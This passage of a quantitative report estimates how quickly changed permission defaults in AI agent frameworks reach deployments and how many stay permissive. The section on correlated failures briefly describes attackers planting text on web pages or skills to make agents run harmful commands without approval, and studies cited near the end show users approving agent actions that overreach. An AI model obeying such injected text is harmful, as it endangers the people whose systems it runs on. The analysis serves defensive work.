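The published figures use different units, so they are easy to combine wrongly. Suppose 100 people use an agent. Ten of them always bypass the prompts and run 30 sessions a week each, while the other 90 keep the default and run 10 each. Together they run 1,200 sessions a week, and 300 of those, or 25 percent, start in bypass mode. Anthropic's figure of 25 percent of sessions could therefore mean that only 10 percent of users have turned the prompts off, if those users are the busiest. It could also mean that a much larger share of users turn them off occasionally.

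The same problem arises between workflows and projects. The projects in Palo Alto Networks' study had about three workflows each. If every workflow independently had a 74.9 percent chance of specifying no permissions, 42 percent of projects would specify none in any of their three workflows, and 98 percent would have at least one workflow that specified none. Saying that 80 percent of projects specify no permissions could therefore mean something different from saying that 80 percent of workflows don't. The company's 80 percent is not directly comparable with Huang and Lin's 84.7 and 74.9 percent.

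Counting individual actions also distorts the results. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an agent that edits hundreds of files appears hundreds of times, while one that sends a single e-mail appears once. The share of tool calls with human involvement therefore mostly describes the busiest agents.

In a fixed group of users, the share who have ever used bypass mode can't fall over time, even if they all return to Manual the next day, but the share who start in bypass mode can. This is part of why the 62 percent and 25 percent figures differ. Anthropic's February and August figures can't be read as a trend, because full auto-approval and starting in bypass mode are different measures.

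To estimate a default's reach, an investigator needs the share of deployments that keep it. The share of users comes close if most people have one installation each, but it undercounts the installations of people who run agents on several machines or servers. The share of sessions is better for estimating how much work agents do under the default, because it gives more weight to heavy users. If only the wrong unit is available, the investigator can convert it using data on sessions or installations per user or, without such data, use a wide range instead of a single number.

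## Measuring how long a changed default takes to arrive

Update lag is the time from the release of a new default until a deployment runs it. It can be minutes or years, and some deployments never update. The lag matters only for deployments that don't override the default.

### Five gates between a decision and a running agent

Suppose the maintainers of `agent-core` decide that agents must ask before running shell commands. Five things have to happen before `ticket-bot` starts asking:

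1. The maintainers publish a release with the new default.
2. The version range in `mail-agent` accepts that release.
3. A developer refreshes the lockfile of `ticket-bot`.
4. A build server builds the application from the new lockfile.
5. The operator deploys the new build and restarts the agent.

Suppose the maintainers publish the release on February 1, and the range in `mail-agent` accepts it. The developer refreshes the lockfile on April 15, the server builds the application that evening, and the operator deploys it on May 3. The update lag is 91 days, 73 of which passed before the developer refreshed the lockfile. A package registry contains evidence only about the first two gates. An investigator needs the project's repository, build logs and deployment records to date the others.

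At the second gate, the version number can stop a change completely:

| Range in the dependent package | New default released as | Does a fresh npm install get it? |
|---|---|---|
| `^1.4.0` | 1.5.0 | Yes |
| `^1.4.0` | 2.0.0 | No |
| `^0.2.3` | 0.2.4 | Yes |
| `^0.2.3` | 0.3.0 | No |

Below version 1.0.0, npm treats an increase in the second version number as a breaking change, so a new default can be held back in a young framework when the same update to a mature one would have gone through. Refreshing the lockfile doesn't help if the range in `mail-agent` excludes the release. Its maintainer first has to test the new version, widen the range and publish a new release. If they number that release as a breaking change too, the range in `ticket-bot` may exclude it.

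The same version number can have a different effect in other ecosystems. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, treats a plain `1.4.0` the way npm treats `^1.4.0`. In Python, `>=1.4.0` accepts 2.0.0. Java projects mostly pin one exact version. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) cites earlier work that found 85.7 percent of Maven libraries did this, and finds that outdated pins are still common. A Python application that specifies `>=1.4.0` could therefore receive a breaking change at its next fresh install, while a Java application with a pinned version would receive it only after someone edits a file.

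### How fixes moved through npm

The most detailed measurements of these delays come from Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019), whose revised study uses npm data up to August 2020. They first examined the commit history behind 231 releases that fixed a vulnerability. The median fix changed 10 lines, while the median release changed 219. In 92 percent of the releases, at most one commit in seven was related to the fix.

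Bundling a change with others in one release can delay it before the update lag begins. The maintainers of socket.io, a library for live communication between browsers and servers, merged a fix on April 27, 2012 and released it 89 days later. In another case from the study, the maintainers of faye, a messaging library, corrected insecure default values in a single commit and shipped it with 45 unrelated commits. Developers who wanted the safer defaults had to accept everything else in the release.

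About 65 percent of the 231 releases were patches, 28 percent were minor releases and 7 percent were major ones. A caret range would have admitted most of them, at least for packages at version 1.0.0 or above. Many downstream developers had fallen too far behind to benefit, however. Chinthanet and colleagues followed 5,417 packages that directly depended on a vulnerable one and eventually either took the fix or dropped the dependency. When the fix was a patch release, these packages responded as follows:

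| Response to a fix released as a patch | Packages | Share of 2,937 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up by a patch version | 625 | 21% |
| Moved up by a minor version | 1,082 | 37% |
| Moved up by a major version | 657 | 22% |
| Removed the dependency | 573 | 20% |

The paper's conclusion gives 17.69 percent for the first row, but the counts give 21.28 percent. Most packages that upgraded had to move up at least one minor version to get a fix that was itself released as a patch. When the fix came in a major release, 54 percent of the 970 affected packages removed the dependency. An agent framework is harder to replace than a small library, so developers would probably respond to a breaking change in its default by removing it less often and staying on the old version more often.

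The researchers then measured the delay at each dependency step for 416,582 downstream packages. Some maintainers had fixed the flaw on the newest branch of their package, and others on an older branch they still supported.

| Steps from the fixed package | Median delay, newest branch | Median delay, older branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 days | 89 days |
| 2 | 157 days | 139 days |
| 3 | 130 days | 101 days |
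| 4 or more | 112 days | 96 days |

Each row gives the delay for one step only. The 130 days in the third row add to the delays at the first two steps, so distant packages did not get the fix sooner than near ones. The branches also differ less than the medians suggest, because the two groups overlapped heavily and the statistical effect was small or negligible.

At the first step, the median delay was 91 days for high-severity vulnerabilities, 194 for medium and 123 for low. A changed permission default usually has no severity rating, so the 91-day figure is probably the least suitable of the three for predicting how fast it will spread.

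Chinthanet and colleagues counted a package as vulnerable if the lowest version in its range was vulnerable. A package that specified `^1.1.0` therefore counted as unfixed even when a fresh install would already have picked a safe 1.1.1, which makes the median delays too long as a measure of when users received the fix. But the medians cover only packages that eventually adopted the fix, so they are too short as a measure of the whole ecosystem.

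### What a fresh install receives

Liu and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by calculating what npm would actually have installed on each date. They followed the dependency trees of 53,541 package releases, each from its publication to the end of 2020. Vulnerabilities entered these trees 243,448 times. In 60 percent of cases the vulnerability disappeared after an average of 371 days, and in the other 40 percent it was still there at the end of the period.

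The 90 percent figure for removable dependencies comes from the paper's introduction, but the detailed results show removal in only 60 percent of cases, or for 84 percent of individual dependency paths. For an estimate, 60 percent is safer.

Similarly, the introduction describes 87 percent as the share of fixes released before publication, but in the results it is the share of removals that happened by then (128,190 of 146,192). This is encouraging for permission defaults. Nobody outside the project could have received a public alert at that point, so most of the fixes must have arrived through ordinary releases within ordinary version ranges, and a new default can arrive the same way. Publication seems to have added little, since only about 16 percent of the 115,000 cases remaining at that point ended in a removal.

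The 371 days start when the vulnerability entered the dependency tree, often long before anyone had written a fix, so they don't measure update lag. The package file of a published release never changes, so the 40 percent describes releases whose version ranges had not let a fix in, directly or through an intermediate package. The developer may have published a better release in the meantime.

Exact version numbers were one likely reason that paths stayed vulnerable. They appeared in 53 percent of those paths and in 26 percent of the paths that cleared. The newest release that the version range accepted was also vulnerable in 62 percent of the paths that stayed vulnerable and 16 percent of those that cleared. An old permission default would persist in the same way if its maintainers published the new value only in a new major version, because the newest release in the old range would still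 contain the old value.

Liu and colleagues studied what a fresh npm install would fetch. Their figures leave out delays from lockfiles, builds and redeployment, so running systems may lag further. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026), a review of research on how far software falls behind the newest releases, reports that the gap grows over time in npm, Maven and Docker. It attributes this to transitive dependencies, versioning policies and the limits of automated tools. The finding does not cover PyPI or Cargo, so it may not apply to the many agent frameworks that are Python packages.

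### What running servers do

Evidence from running systems is less encouraging. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for servers running Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own hardware. They found 152,137 addresses. For each of five vulnerabilities, they listed the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study.

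Only 0.43 to 2.90 percent of these addresses had upgraded, depending on the vulnerability. Between 30 and 65 percent had disappeared, and the rest still reported an old version. Meanwhile, the share of all visible servers with an old version fell quickly, from 55 to 24 percent in seven months for one vulnerability and from 61 to 41 percent in two months for another.

The two results are compatible because the population kept changing. As with retention rates, newcomers can shift the overall share even if nobody changes an existing deployment. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that a falling share is weak evidence that operators are patching. Some newcomers ran old software, though: for each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after the starting date with a version older than the fix.

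However, these figures count internet addresses rather than machines, and the median address was visible on only five days. A normal way to update a cloud server is to replace it with a new one at a different address, which counts as a disappearance and an arrival rather than an upgrade. The upgrade rate is also a share of all the starting addresses, including those that vanished. Among those that remained, it could have been as high as about 8 percent. Ollama is a model server, not an agent harness, but people install and abandon it in similar ways.

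For agents, the best evidence comes from OpenClaw. Version 2026.1.29, released on January 29, 2026, fixed a flaw that let a malicious link steal a user's access token and take control of the agent. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the flaw became public on February 3 and also affected gateways that listened only on their own machine. Techzine reported that most of the exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's scan ran older versions, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63 percent of deployments were vulnerable.

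The scan results came out about eleven days after the fix, too early to show how many operators updated in the end. They also do not show that 37 percent had updated by then, because the number of installations was growing extremely fast and anyone who installed OpenClaw after January 29 would normally have received the fixed version. If the 63 percent refers to all 40,214 instances that SecurityScorecard found, about 25,300 were vulnerable, which is more than the 21,639 instances that Censys had found in total on January 31. The two companies searched differently, so the comparison is loose, but the figures are consistent with almost no one having updated an existing installation.

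Another scan points to the same slow start. On February 3, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 91 percent of 17,470 control panels still displayed one of the project's two earlier names. The displayed name indicates the version only roughly, but the scan also used the names of script files that OpenClaw's web interface loads. These names change with the files' contents, so they can identify the build. An investigator could measure update lag directly, at least for gateways reachable from the internet, by matching the file names to releases and scanning the same gateways every week.

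### Update tools, waiting periods and coding agents

Tools can shorten the wait for a lockfile refresh. When a new release of a dependency appears, Dependabot, GitHub's update service, opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which projects with automated pull requests updated 1.6 times as often as those without such tools. Maintainers merged only about a third of those requests, and often rejected or ignored the others because they feared that the update would break something.

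Maintainers who merge an update can do so quickly. In most of the repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied, the median time to merge was about 19 hours, and in those that had adopted the waiting period described below, it was 11 hours. But these were popular projects, and the medians exclude requests that nobody merged. Only 1,529 of 9,165 popular repositories (17 percent) had a Dependabot configuration file, though some of the others may have used a different tool.

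A *cooldown* is a waiting period that deliberately delays updates. If an attacker publishes a malicious release, a project that updates within hours may install it before anyone notices. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a review of 21 supply chain incidents. In several of them, maintainers or the registry withdrew the malicious release within hours. GitHub made cooldowns available as an option in July 2025. By the end of April 2026, 135 of 1,462 active repositories with Dependabot (9 percent) had adopted one, and most of those chose seven days.

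After ten months, 9 percent of the repositories had voluntarily adopted a cooldown. GitHub then made it the default. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days before proposing an ordinary update unless the project chooses otherwise, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Because GitHub made the change on its own servers, it applied to every project that had left the setting alone.

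Three days adds little to a 164-day delay, but for a project that merges updates in 19 hours, it would extend the time from release to merge to about 91 hours, nearly five times as long. Security updates are exempt, but according to GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024), a public disclosure triggers them, and only in repositories where someone has switched them on. Unless the maintainers publish an advisory, a stricter default is delayed like any other update.

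Coding agents now choose some dependencies and their versions. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests written by agents. Only 1.3 percent added a new dependency, and three quarters of those specified a version. An agent may well pick a version that was current when its model was trained. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46 percent of the time, more often than people did.

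When a coding agent chooses an outdated version, the effect depends on how it specifies that version. If it writes `^1.4.0` and the stricter default arrived in 1.5.0, a fresh install still gets the new default. If it writes `1.4.0`, or if the change arrived in 2.0.0, even a brand-new project gets the old one. Coding agents could therefore keep adding deployments with an old default long after the maintainers have replaced it.

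Telling the agent to prefer the latest stable release may help, but the agent may still choose an older one. *YUL* (2026) presents a stronger control that checks the registry whenever an agent declares a dependency, blocks the change if the version is out of date, and gives the agent the newest version number. This would make new defaults arrive sooner, but it would also remove the protection a cooldown gives against a malicious new release.

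### Four channels compared

The same change can take an hour or never arrive, depending on how a deployment gets its settings. The table compares the main channels.

| Channel | What has to happen | Evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Product whose vendor controls the setting | The vendor changes it and the program fetches the new value | Hours, or at once for a service on the vendor's servers |
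| Library within a version range | Somebody refreshes the lockfile, rebuilds and redeploys | Fresh npm installs eventually lost 60% of vulnerabilities; running systems may lag further |
| Pinned library | Somebody edits the version number, then rebuilds and redeploys | Median of 164 days for a first edit, counting only projects that made one |
| Copied file | Somebody notices the change and edits the copy | 79% of copied skills lacked the original's changes after at most seven months |

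The first channel is fast only if the vendor applies the change to existing customers, which GitHub chose not to do when it restricted the Actions token. The figure for pinned libraries is approximate because Chinthanet and colleagues combined pinned dependencies with ranges. It fits pinned libraries best, since they cannot receive a fix until someone changes the pinned version.

A single deployment can get its settings through several channels. An agent might take its permission mode from a pinned framework, its allow rules from a copied template and its company policy from a server. An investigator should measure the lag for the channel that carries the setting being studied, since the template may be old even if the policy updates quickly. Fast channels also deliver looser defaults as quickly as stricter ones.

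### A curve for the share still waiting

A simple formula can turn these observations into a forecast. Let *S*(*t*) be the share of the original deployments that still run the old default at time *t* after the release:

*S*(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) · 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *p* is the share of deployments that will never update, and *h* is the median update lag of the rest. *S* starts at 1 and falls toward *p*. In each period of length *h*, half of the deployments that have yet to update, but eventually will, do so.

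With *p* = 0.4 and *h* = 12 months, 70 percent of deployments still run the old default after one year (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), and 55 percent do after two. It takes about 31 months for half of all deployments to update, although the median for those that ever update is 12. If *p* were 0.5 or more, the updated share would never reach half.

| Never update (*p*) | Median lag of the rest (*h*) | Still on the old default after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
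|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 months | 90% | 70% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 164 days | 81% | 53% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 12 months | 86% | 55% | 33% |

A shorter lag makes more difference than a smaller group of holdouts in the first months, but less after two years.

The values in the first row are illustrations based loosely on the npm studies. The 40 percent comes from package releases that never change, and some of those vulnerabilities might have disappeared after Liu and colleagues stopped observing them. The 12 months is close to the 371-day average, but that average is a mean rather than a median and includes time before a fix existed. The 164 days in the second row is a measured median, but it covers only the first dependency step and only the time until the package file was edited.

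The shape of the curve is also too simple. If delays followed it exactly, a median of 164 days would imply a mean of about 237. Chinthanet and colleagues measured a mean of 312 days, which suggests that some projects update quickly and others take far longer than the formula predicts. A forecast based on the median will tend to be too optimistic about the later years, so an investigator with data on individual deployments should plot the observed shares and use the formula only to extend them.

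When a changed default must pass through several dependencies in turn, the median total wait is longer than the sum of the median delays. If `mail-agent` must update before `ticket-bot` can, and the two delays are independent, each with a median of six months, the median total is about 14.5 months rather than 12, because a few delays at each step are very long.

Finally, the formula covers only deployments that existed when the new default came out and are still running. Newer deployments need a separate count because some of them will install an old release. Adding them to the curve would repeat the error seen in the Ollama data, where growth in the number of deployments looked like operators diligently upgrading.

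## Estimating the effect across a million deployments

Turning these rates into a number of deployments requires *N*, the total number of deployments that run on the framework. Most frameworks have no direct count of deployments, so investigators use downloads, dependents, repositories, active users or scanned instances instead. These counts can differ widely. LangChain gets about 159 million downloads a month, and GitHub lists about 279,700 repositories that depend on it, or roughly 570 monthly downloads per repository.

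### What a download counts

A package registry counts a download each time it sends out a package file. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the total includes downloads by build servers, by robots that fetch every package for analysis, and by mirrors, which are other organisations' copies of the registry. The total excludes installs from a machine's cache of earlier downloads, so a developer who reinstalls a package twenty times may be counted once, while a build server that starts from an empty machine is counted every time. npm offers the figures only as "directional indicators" and says they are not the number of users.

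The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls PyPI's counts "highly inaccurate" and notes that mirrors can raise or lower them. According to PyPI Stats, a site that publishes the counts, mirrors probably hide users of popular packages, because one download can serve a whole company, and inflate the counts of rarely used ones. Estève's *PyPI in the face* shows that the inflation can be substantial. Skore, a young machine learning package, had 2,214 downloads in March 2025, of which 771 came from the mirroring program bandersnatch and 642 from the two usual Python package managers, pip and uv, combined.

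Download counts still include automated builds after mirrors are removed. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of whether signs of popularity lead people to download software, filters out known bots and calls the remainder human downloads, but a build server that runs pip would pass the filter. A field in PyPI's logs marks some automated builds, but for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, it marks only 10 to 15 percent of downloads. Estève found that over half of the library's downloads on one day in May 2025 came from Amazon Linux, which people mostly run on cloud servers, and suspects that automated cloud jobs account for most of the downloads. Scikit-learn has about 100 million downloads a month and 1.2 million visitors to its website, or about 83 downloads per visitor.

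Recent figures for agent software are similar in size. The table's MCP figures come from ecosyste.ms, and its LangChain and LangGraph figures come from the *langchain* and *langgraph* pages on pepy.tech. LangGraph is a framework for agents that keep their state between steps.

| Package | Downloads in a month | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK for Python | 235.2 million | November 2026 |
| LangChain | 159.0 million | Early November 2026 |
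| LangGraph | 61.4 million | Mid-November 2026 |

Trackers report different download counts even for the same package. When LangChain's newest version was 1.4.3, pepy.tech listed 170.0 million downloads in 30 days, while *Best Alternatives to mcp*, from a different PyPI Stats site than the one above, listed 89.8 million a month. Both sites warn that their counts can include downloads by build servers, so those downloads do not explain the gap. Some tools count only downloads made with pip, but that may not explain it either. In one day's data from hugovk, in *A surprising thing about PyPI's BigQuery data*, pip made 1.12 billion downloads and uv made 117 million, so excluding uv would have reduced their combined total by less than a tenth.

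The figures for MCP as a whole are also imprecise. On July 28, 2026, the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads for its main SDKs. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said they had recently passed 400 million. Both statements can be true, but the difference between the two figures is larger than LangGraph's total.

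### Dependents, repositories, users and scans

A count of dependents gives the number of packages or repositories that declare the framework as a dependency. Automated downloads don't inflate this count, but it can be badly incomplete. Ecosyste.ms lists no dependent packages and one dependent repository for the MCP SDK for Python. It also lists no dependent packages for the TypeScript SDK, which has 150 million monthly downloads. Majeed and colleagues found about 1,400 applications that use an official MCP SDK, so these zeros must reflect missing data.

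Stars and forks on GitHub measure interest. *All Repositories*, an undated dashboard of MCP projects, shows 261 times as many monthly downloads for the Python SDK as for the C# SDK, but only 5.4 times as many stars. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) describes how npm's search combined stars, forks, downloads, dependents and three other measures into one popularity score. A score like this can rank packages, but it has no unit, so nobody can convert it into deployments.

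Repositories can also contain traces of the agents that worked on them, such as settings files and signed commits. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects had such traces in October 2025. Searching for only one kind of trace misses many projects. More than 40 percent of the projects with traces had none in their commits, and 20 percent of the projects with agent guidance or configuration files kept all of those files out of the shared repository.

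When two searches look for different traces, their overlap can help estimate how many repositories both missed. If one search finds *a* repositories, another finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose a search of settings files finds 4,000 repositories, a search of commits finds 3,000, and 1,200 appear in both. Together they found 5,800 different repositories, and the estimated total is 10,000, so both missed an estimated 4,200. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Developers who hide the settings file may well hide the commit signature too, which would make the estimate too low. Neither search covers private repositories.

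Vendors can count active users, but what they count may change. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly active users in June. In July, the Chinese outlet 字母榜 pointed out in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI had merged Codex and ChatGPT Work in its count without explaining what made a user active. By October, the combined figure was above 40 million, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). Some of the eightfold rise therefore comes from the change of definition. An investigator would still have to convert the users into deployments.

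Framework maintainers often have no list of users. npm once estimated its number of users from IP addresses, sessions and the 4 million people who visited its website in 90 days, and acknowledged many sources of error. Internet scans find running installations, but only those that outsiders can reach, as the OpenClaw counts showed.

For LangChain, these measures leave *N* very uncertain. A laptop with the package in its cache may download nothing all month, while a build server that starts clean 30 times a day makes about 900 downloads. The 159 million downloads a month would mean 15.9 million deployments at an average of 10 downloads each, or 159,000 at an average of 1,000.

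### The formula and a worked case

Let *D*(*t*) be the number of deployments still on the old default at time *t* after the maintainers release a new one:

*D*(*t*) = *N* × *L* × *R* × *U*(*t*)

*L* is layer survival, the share of deployments in which the intermediate layers leave the default unchanged. *R* is the retention rate, and *U*(*t*) is the share not yet updated. Each factor is a share of the deployments left after applying the previous factors.

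Suppose `agent-core` runs in 1,000,000 deployments and by default lets agents run shell commands without asking. Two layers each override this default with probability 0.2, so *L*, the share of deployments that receive it, is 0.8², or 0.64. That is 640,000 deployments. If 80 percent of those keep the default, 512,000 let agents run shell commands without asking.

The maintainers then release a version in which agents must ask. Thirty percent of the 512,000 belong to vendors that host agents for their customers and update them centrally. Another 40 percent follow a version range, and the remaining 30 percent use a pinned version or a copy of the framework's code. This last group excludes copied settings files, which *L* already accounts for as overrides.

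| How the new default arrives | Deployments | Still on the old default after a year | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates | 153,600 | 5% | 7,680 |
| Through a version range | 204,800 | 32.5% | 66,560 |
| Somebody edits a pin or replaces a copy | 153,600 | 70% | 107,520 |
| All | 512,000 | 35.5% | 181,760 |

After a year, about 182,000 deployments still run under the old default, and about 330,000 have received the new one. Some users will dislike the prompts and may loosen the setting again. If they do so on a quarter of the updated deployments, 83,000 return to a permissive value, which brings the permissive total to about 264,000. The stricter default has then reduced the number of permissive deployments by 48 percent. If they do so on 62 percent, the total is about 387,000 and the reduction is only 25 percent.

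These totals exclude the other 488,000 deployments. In 360,000 of them an intermediate layer set the value, and in 128,000 the user did. Some of those values may be at least as permissive as the old default.

The totals also exclude deployments created during the year. If there are 500,000 of these and a tenth use an old release, perhaps from an outdated template, applying the same layer survival and retention rates adds 25,600 deployments to the 182,000.

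### Measured, transferred and assumed inputs

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000,000 | Assumed | A round number |
| Layers | 2 | Transferred | Depth of package trees for language-model software in general |
| Chance that a layer overrides | 0.2 | Assumed | None |
| Retention rate | 0.80 | Transferred | GitHub projects and workflows that set no token permissions |
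| Shares of the three delivery routes | 30%, 40%, 30% | Assumed | None |
| Vendor-updated, still old after a year | 5% | Assumed | Allows for customers who delay or refuse updates |
| Range-following, still old after a year | 32.5% | Assumed | 10% never update; median lag of the rest is 6 months |
| Pinned or copied, still old after a year | 70% | Transferred | Loosely from npm: 40% never update; median lag of the rest is 12 months |
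| Updated deployments that loosen the setting | 25% or 62% | Measured on another agent | Claude Code sessions and users |

Only the last row comes from people using an agent's permission default, and its two figures fit this case imperfectly. The 25 percent is a share of sessions, and the 62 percent includes people who silenced the prompt for only one shell command, so many of the 387,000 deployments might still require approval before most commands. Both figures come from Claude Code users, most of whom can answer a prompt. An application that runs unattended on a server will stop at the first prompt, so its operator has a much stronger reason to restore the old value. The share of such deployments that loosen the default could well exceed 62 percent.

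Retention is a better match because GitHub's old token default was also permissive. However, 0.80 may be too high because some administrators had restricted the token.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the worked case, with 25 percent of updated deployments loosening the setting. This gives a baseline of 264,000 permissive deployments after a year. The ranges are judgments about what is plausible.

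| Input | Range | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 300,000 to 3 million | 79,000 | 793,000 |
| Chance that a layer overrides | 0.5 to 0.05 | 103,000 | 373,000 |
| Updated deployments that loosen the setting | 5% to 62% | 198,000 | 387,000 |
| Layers | 4 to 1 | 169,000 | 330,000 |
| Vendor, range and pinned shares | 60/30/10 to 10/30/60 | 204,000 | 329,000 |
| Retention rate | 0.60 to 0.95 | 198,000 | 314,000 |
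| Range-following, still old | 15% to 70% | 237,000 | 322,000 |
| Pinned or copied, still old | 50% to 90% | 241,000 | 287,000 |
| Vendor-updated, still old | 0% to 20% | 259,000 | 282,000 |

The number of deployments affects the estimate most by far, even though its range in the table is ten times narrower than the LangChain downloads would allow. The chance that a layer overrides the default has the next largest effect, and its value is still a guess. An investigator with limited time should work on these two before refining the update lag.

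The ranking changes if the question is how much good the stricter default does in proportion. The number of deployments, the layers and the retention rate multiply the totals before and after the change equally, so they cancel. The share of permissive deployments that remains is

*U* + (1 − *U*) × *g*

where *g* is the share of updated deployments that loosen the setting again. In the worked case this is 0.355 + 0.645 × 0.25, or about 52 percent, whether the framework has ten thousand deployments or ten million. Maintainers who want to compare two ways of releasing a change can therefore do so without knowing how many deployments they have.

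The upper end of 70 percent for range-following deployments applies if the maintainers change the default only in a new major version, which most ranges would exclude. The number of deployments still on the old default after a year would then rise from 182,000 to 259,000. This can happen with the MCP SDK for Python. Version 2 is now the stable release, and on its *MCP Python SDK* page, Model Context Protocol tells users who stay on version 1 to cap their requirement below 2. Version 1 still receives critical fixes and security patches, but a default changed only in version 2 would not reach anyone who follows this advice.

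Setting every input except the number of layers to its lowest value gives about 6,300 permissive deployments, and setting those inputs to their highest values gives about 2.3 million. Neither extreme is likely, since it would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. A better way to express the uncertainty is to draw the inputs at random from their ranges many thousands of times, calculate the result each time, and report the middle 90 percent of the results. If two inputs tend to move together, their draws should be correlated. For example, operators who pin versions for unattended servers may also be the most likely to turn off prompts.

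### From exposure to harm

A permissive setting exposes a deployment to harm, but harm occurs only if the agent attempts something harmful, the setting allows it, and nothing else contains the damage. An agent that never asks for approval can do little damage in an empty container with no credentials, while one with access to a company's production database can do a lot of damage after a single careless approval.

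If a quarter of the updated deployments loosen the setting, about 248,000 remain that ask users for permission. If one deployment in 1,000 attempts a harmful command each year, and users refuse 40 percent of those commands, the new default stops about 100 harmful commands a year. The attempt and refusal rates are pure assumptions, but they illustrate how a change that affects hundreds of thousands of deployments can prevent far fewer incidents.

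The refusal rate could easily be lower than 40 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The survey cannot show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

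Prompts can help in ways this calculation misses, since a user who sees an odd request may stop the whole session. An estimate of harm should therefore come from comparing incidents in deployments with and without the prompt, not from multiplying the number of exposed deployments by a guess.

### When many deployments fail together

A shared default can also make incidents cluster. An attacker who finds text that makes agents run a harmful command can put it on a popular web page or in a popular skill, and it may work on every deployment that runs such commands without requiring approval. The attacker can learn the default from the framework's public code instead of studying each target.

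If each of the 181,760 deployments still on the old default has a 1 percent chance of compromise in a year, the expected number of compromised deployments is about 1,818. If the compromises are independent, the standard deviation is about 42, so the number will be between 1,700 and 1,950 in nearly every year. If the 1 percent chance is instead of a single attack that works on all of them, the expected number is still about 1,818, but all 181,760 are compromised in one year out of 100 on average and none in the rest.

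Real cases lie between these two. If any two deployments have the same correlation *ρ* between their failures, and each fails with probability *p*, the variance of the number that fail among *n* deployments is

*n* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*]

When *ρ* = 0, the deployments are independent. Raising *ρ* to just 0.01 increases the standard deviation from 42 to about 1,800, which is as large as the expected number. A correlation too weak to notice between two deployments can therefore cause most of the variation in the total across 180,000, and a few quiet years are then poor evidence that the default is safe.

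Strict defaults can also fail across many deployments at once. If a framework relies on a sandbox and the sandbox has a flaw, every deployment that relies on it is exposed. Central control has the same weakness, because a wrong value from the vendor reaches its whole group within hours, although a correction arrives just as fast. The 153,600 deployments with pinned or copied code are slow to receive any correction, so an attacker can keep exploiting them the longest.

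### Checking the estimate against real settings

Download logs record the version, so they offer an easy first check on update lag. In the quarter before early November 2026, LangChain's most downloaded release accounted for only 2.8 percent of its downloads. Three of the top eight releases predated version 1.0, and they made up 41 percent of the downloads among those eight. As of the same month, one release of LangGraph accounted for 19.9 percent of its quarterly downloads. Old releases of LangChain are evidently still in use, but download shares don't measure shares of deployments. Scikit-learn's most downloaded release in 2025 dated from Christmas 2021. Estève looked into its link with Python 3.7, an outdated version of the language, and found that 92.4 percent of Python 3.7 downloads came from one version of Amazon Linux. A few automated systems that reinstall an old package all day could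 make it look far more common than it is.

A survey of real settings would test the estimate properly. For each deployment in a random sample, the investigator would record the framework version, the permission mode in force, which layer set it, any broad allow rules and the route by which updates arrive. Under the worked case, with 25 percent loosening, a sample of 1,000 deployments taken after a year should contain roughly:

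- 360 in which an intermediate layer set the value
- 128 in which the user had replaced the old default
- 182 still on the old default
- 83 that received the new default and loosened it
- 248 that ask before running shell commands

Checking all five groups is important because errors can cancel. If layers override the default much less often than assumed but users change it much more often, the survey could still find about 182 deployments on the old default. The forecast would then be right by luck and would fail for the next framework.

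A simple random sample of about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*² deployments is enough to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e* at 95 percent confidence. Estimating the 35.5 percent share that have not updated to within 3 percentage points requires about 980 deployments that had kept the old default. Only 512 in every 1,000 deployments belong to that group, so the investigator would have to examine about 1,900 in all.

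Finding a random sample is the harder problem. Madatha sampled only public projects that already had configuration files, so the sample cannot show how many projects rely on defaults without one. Surveys of developers reach private projects but have other errors. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions for their survey, which paid US$6, and kept 203. They kept 79 of the 91 from Prolific, a paid research panel, but only 124 of the 492 from social media and referrals. In five submissions, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 53 percent of the 115 survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, so that sample does not reflect where agents run.

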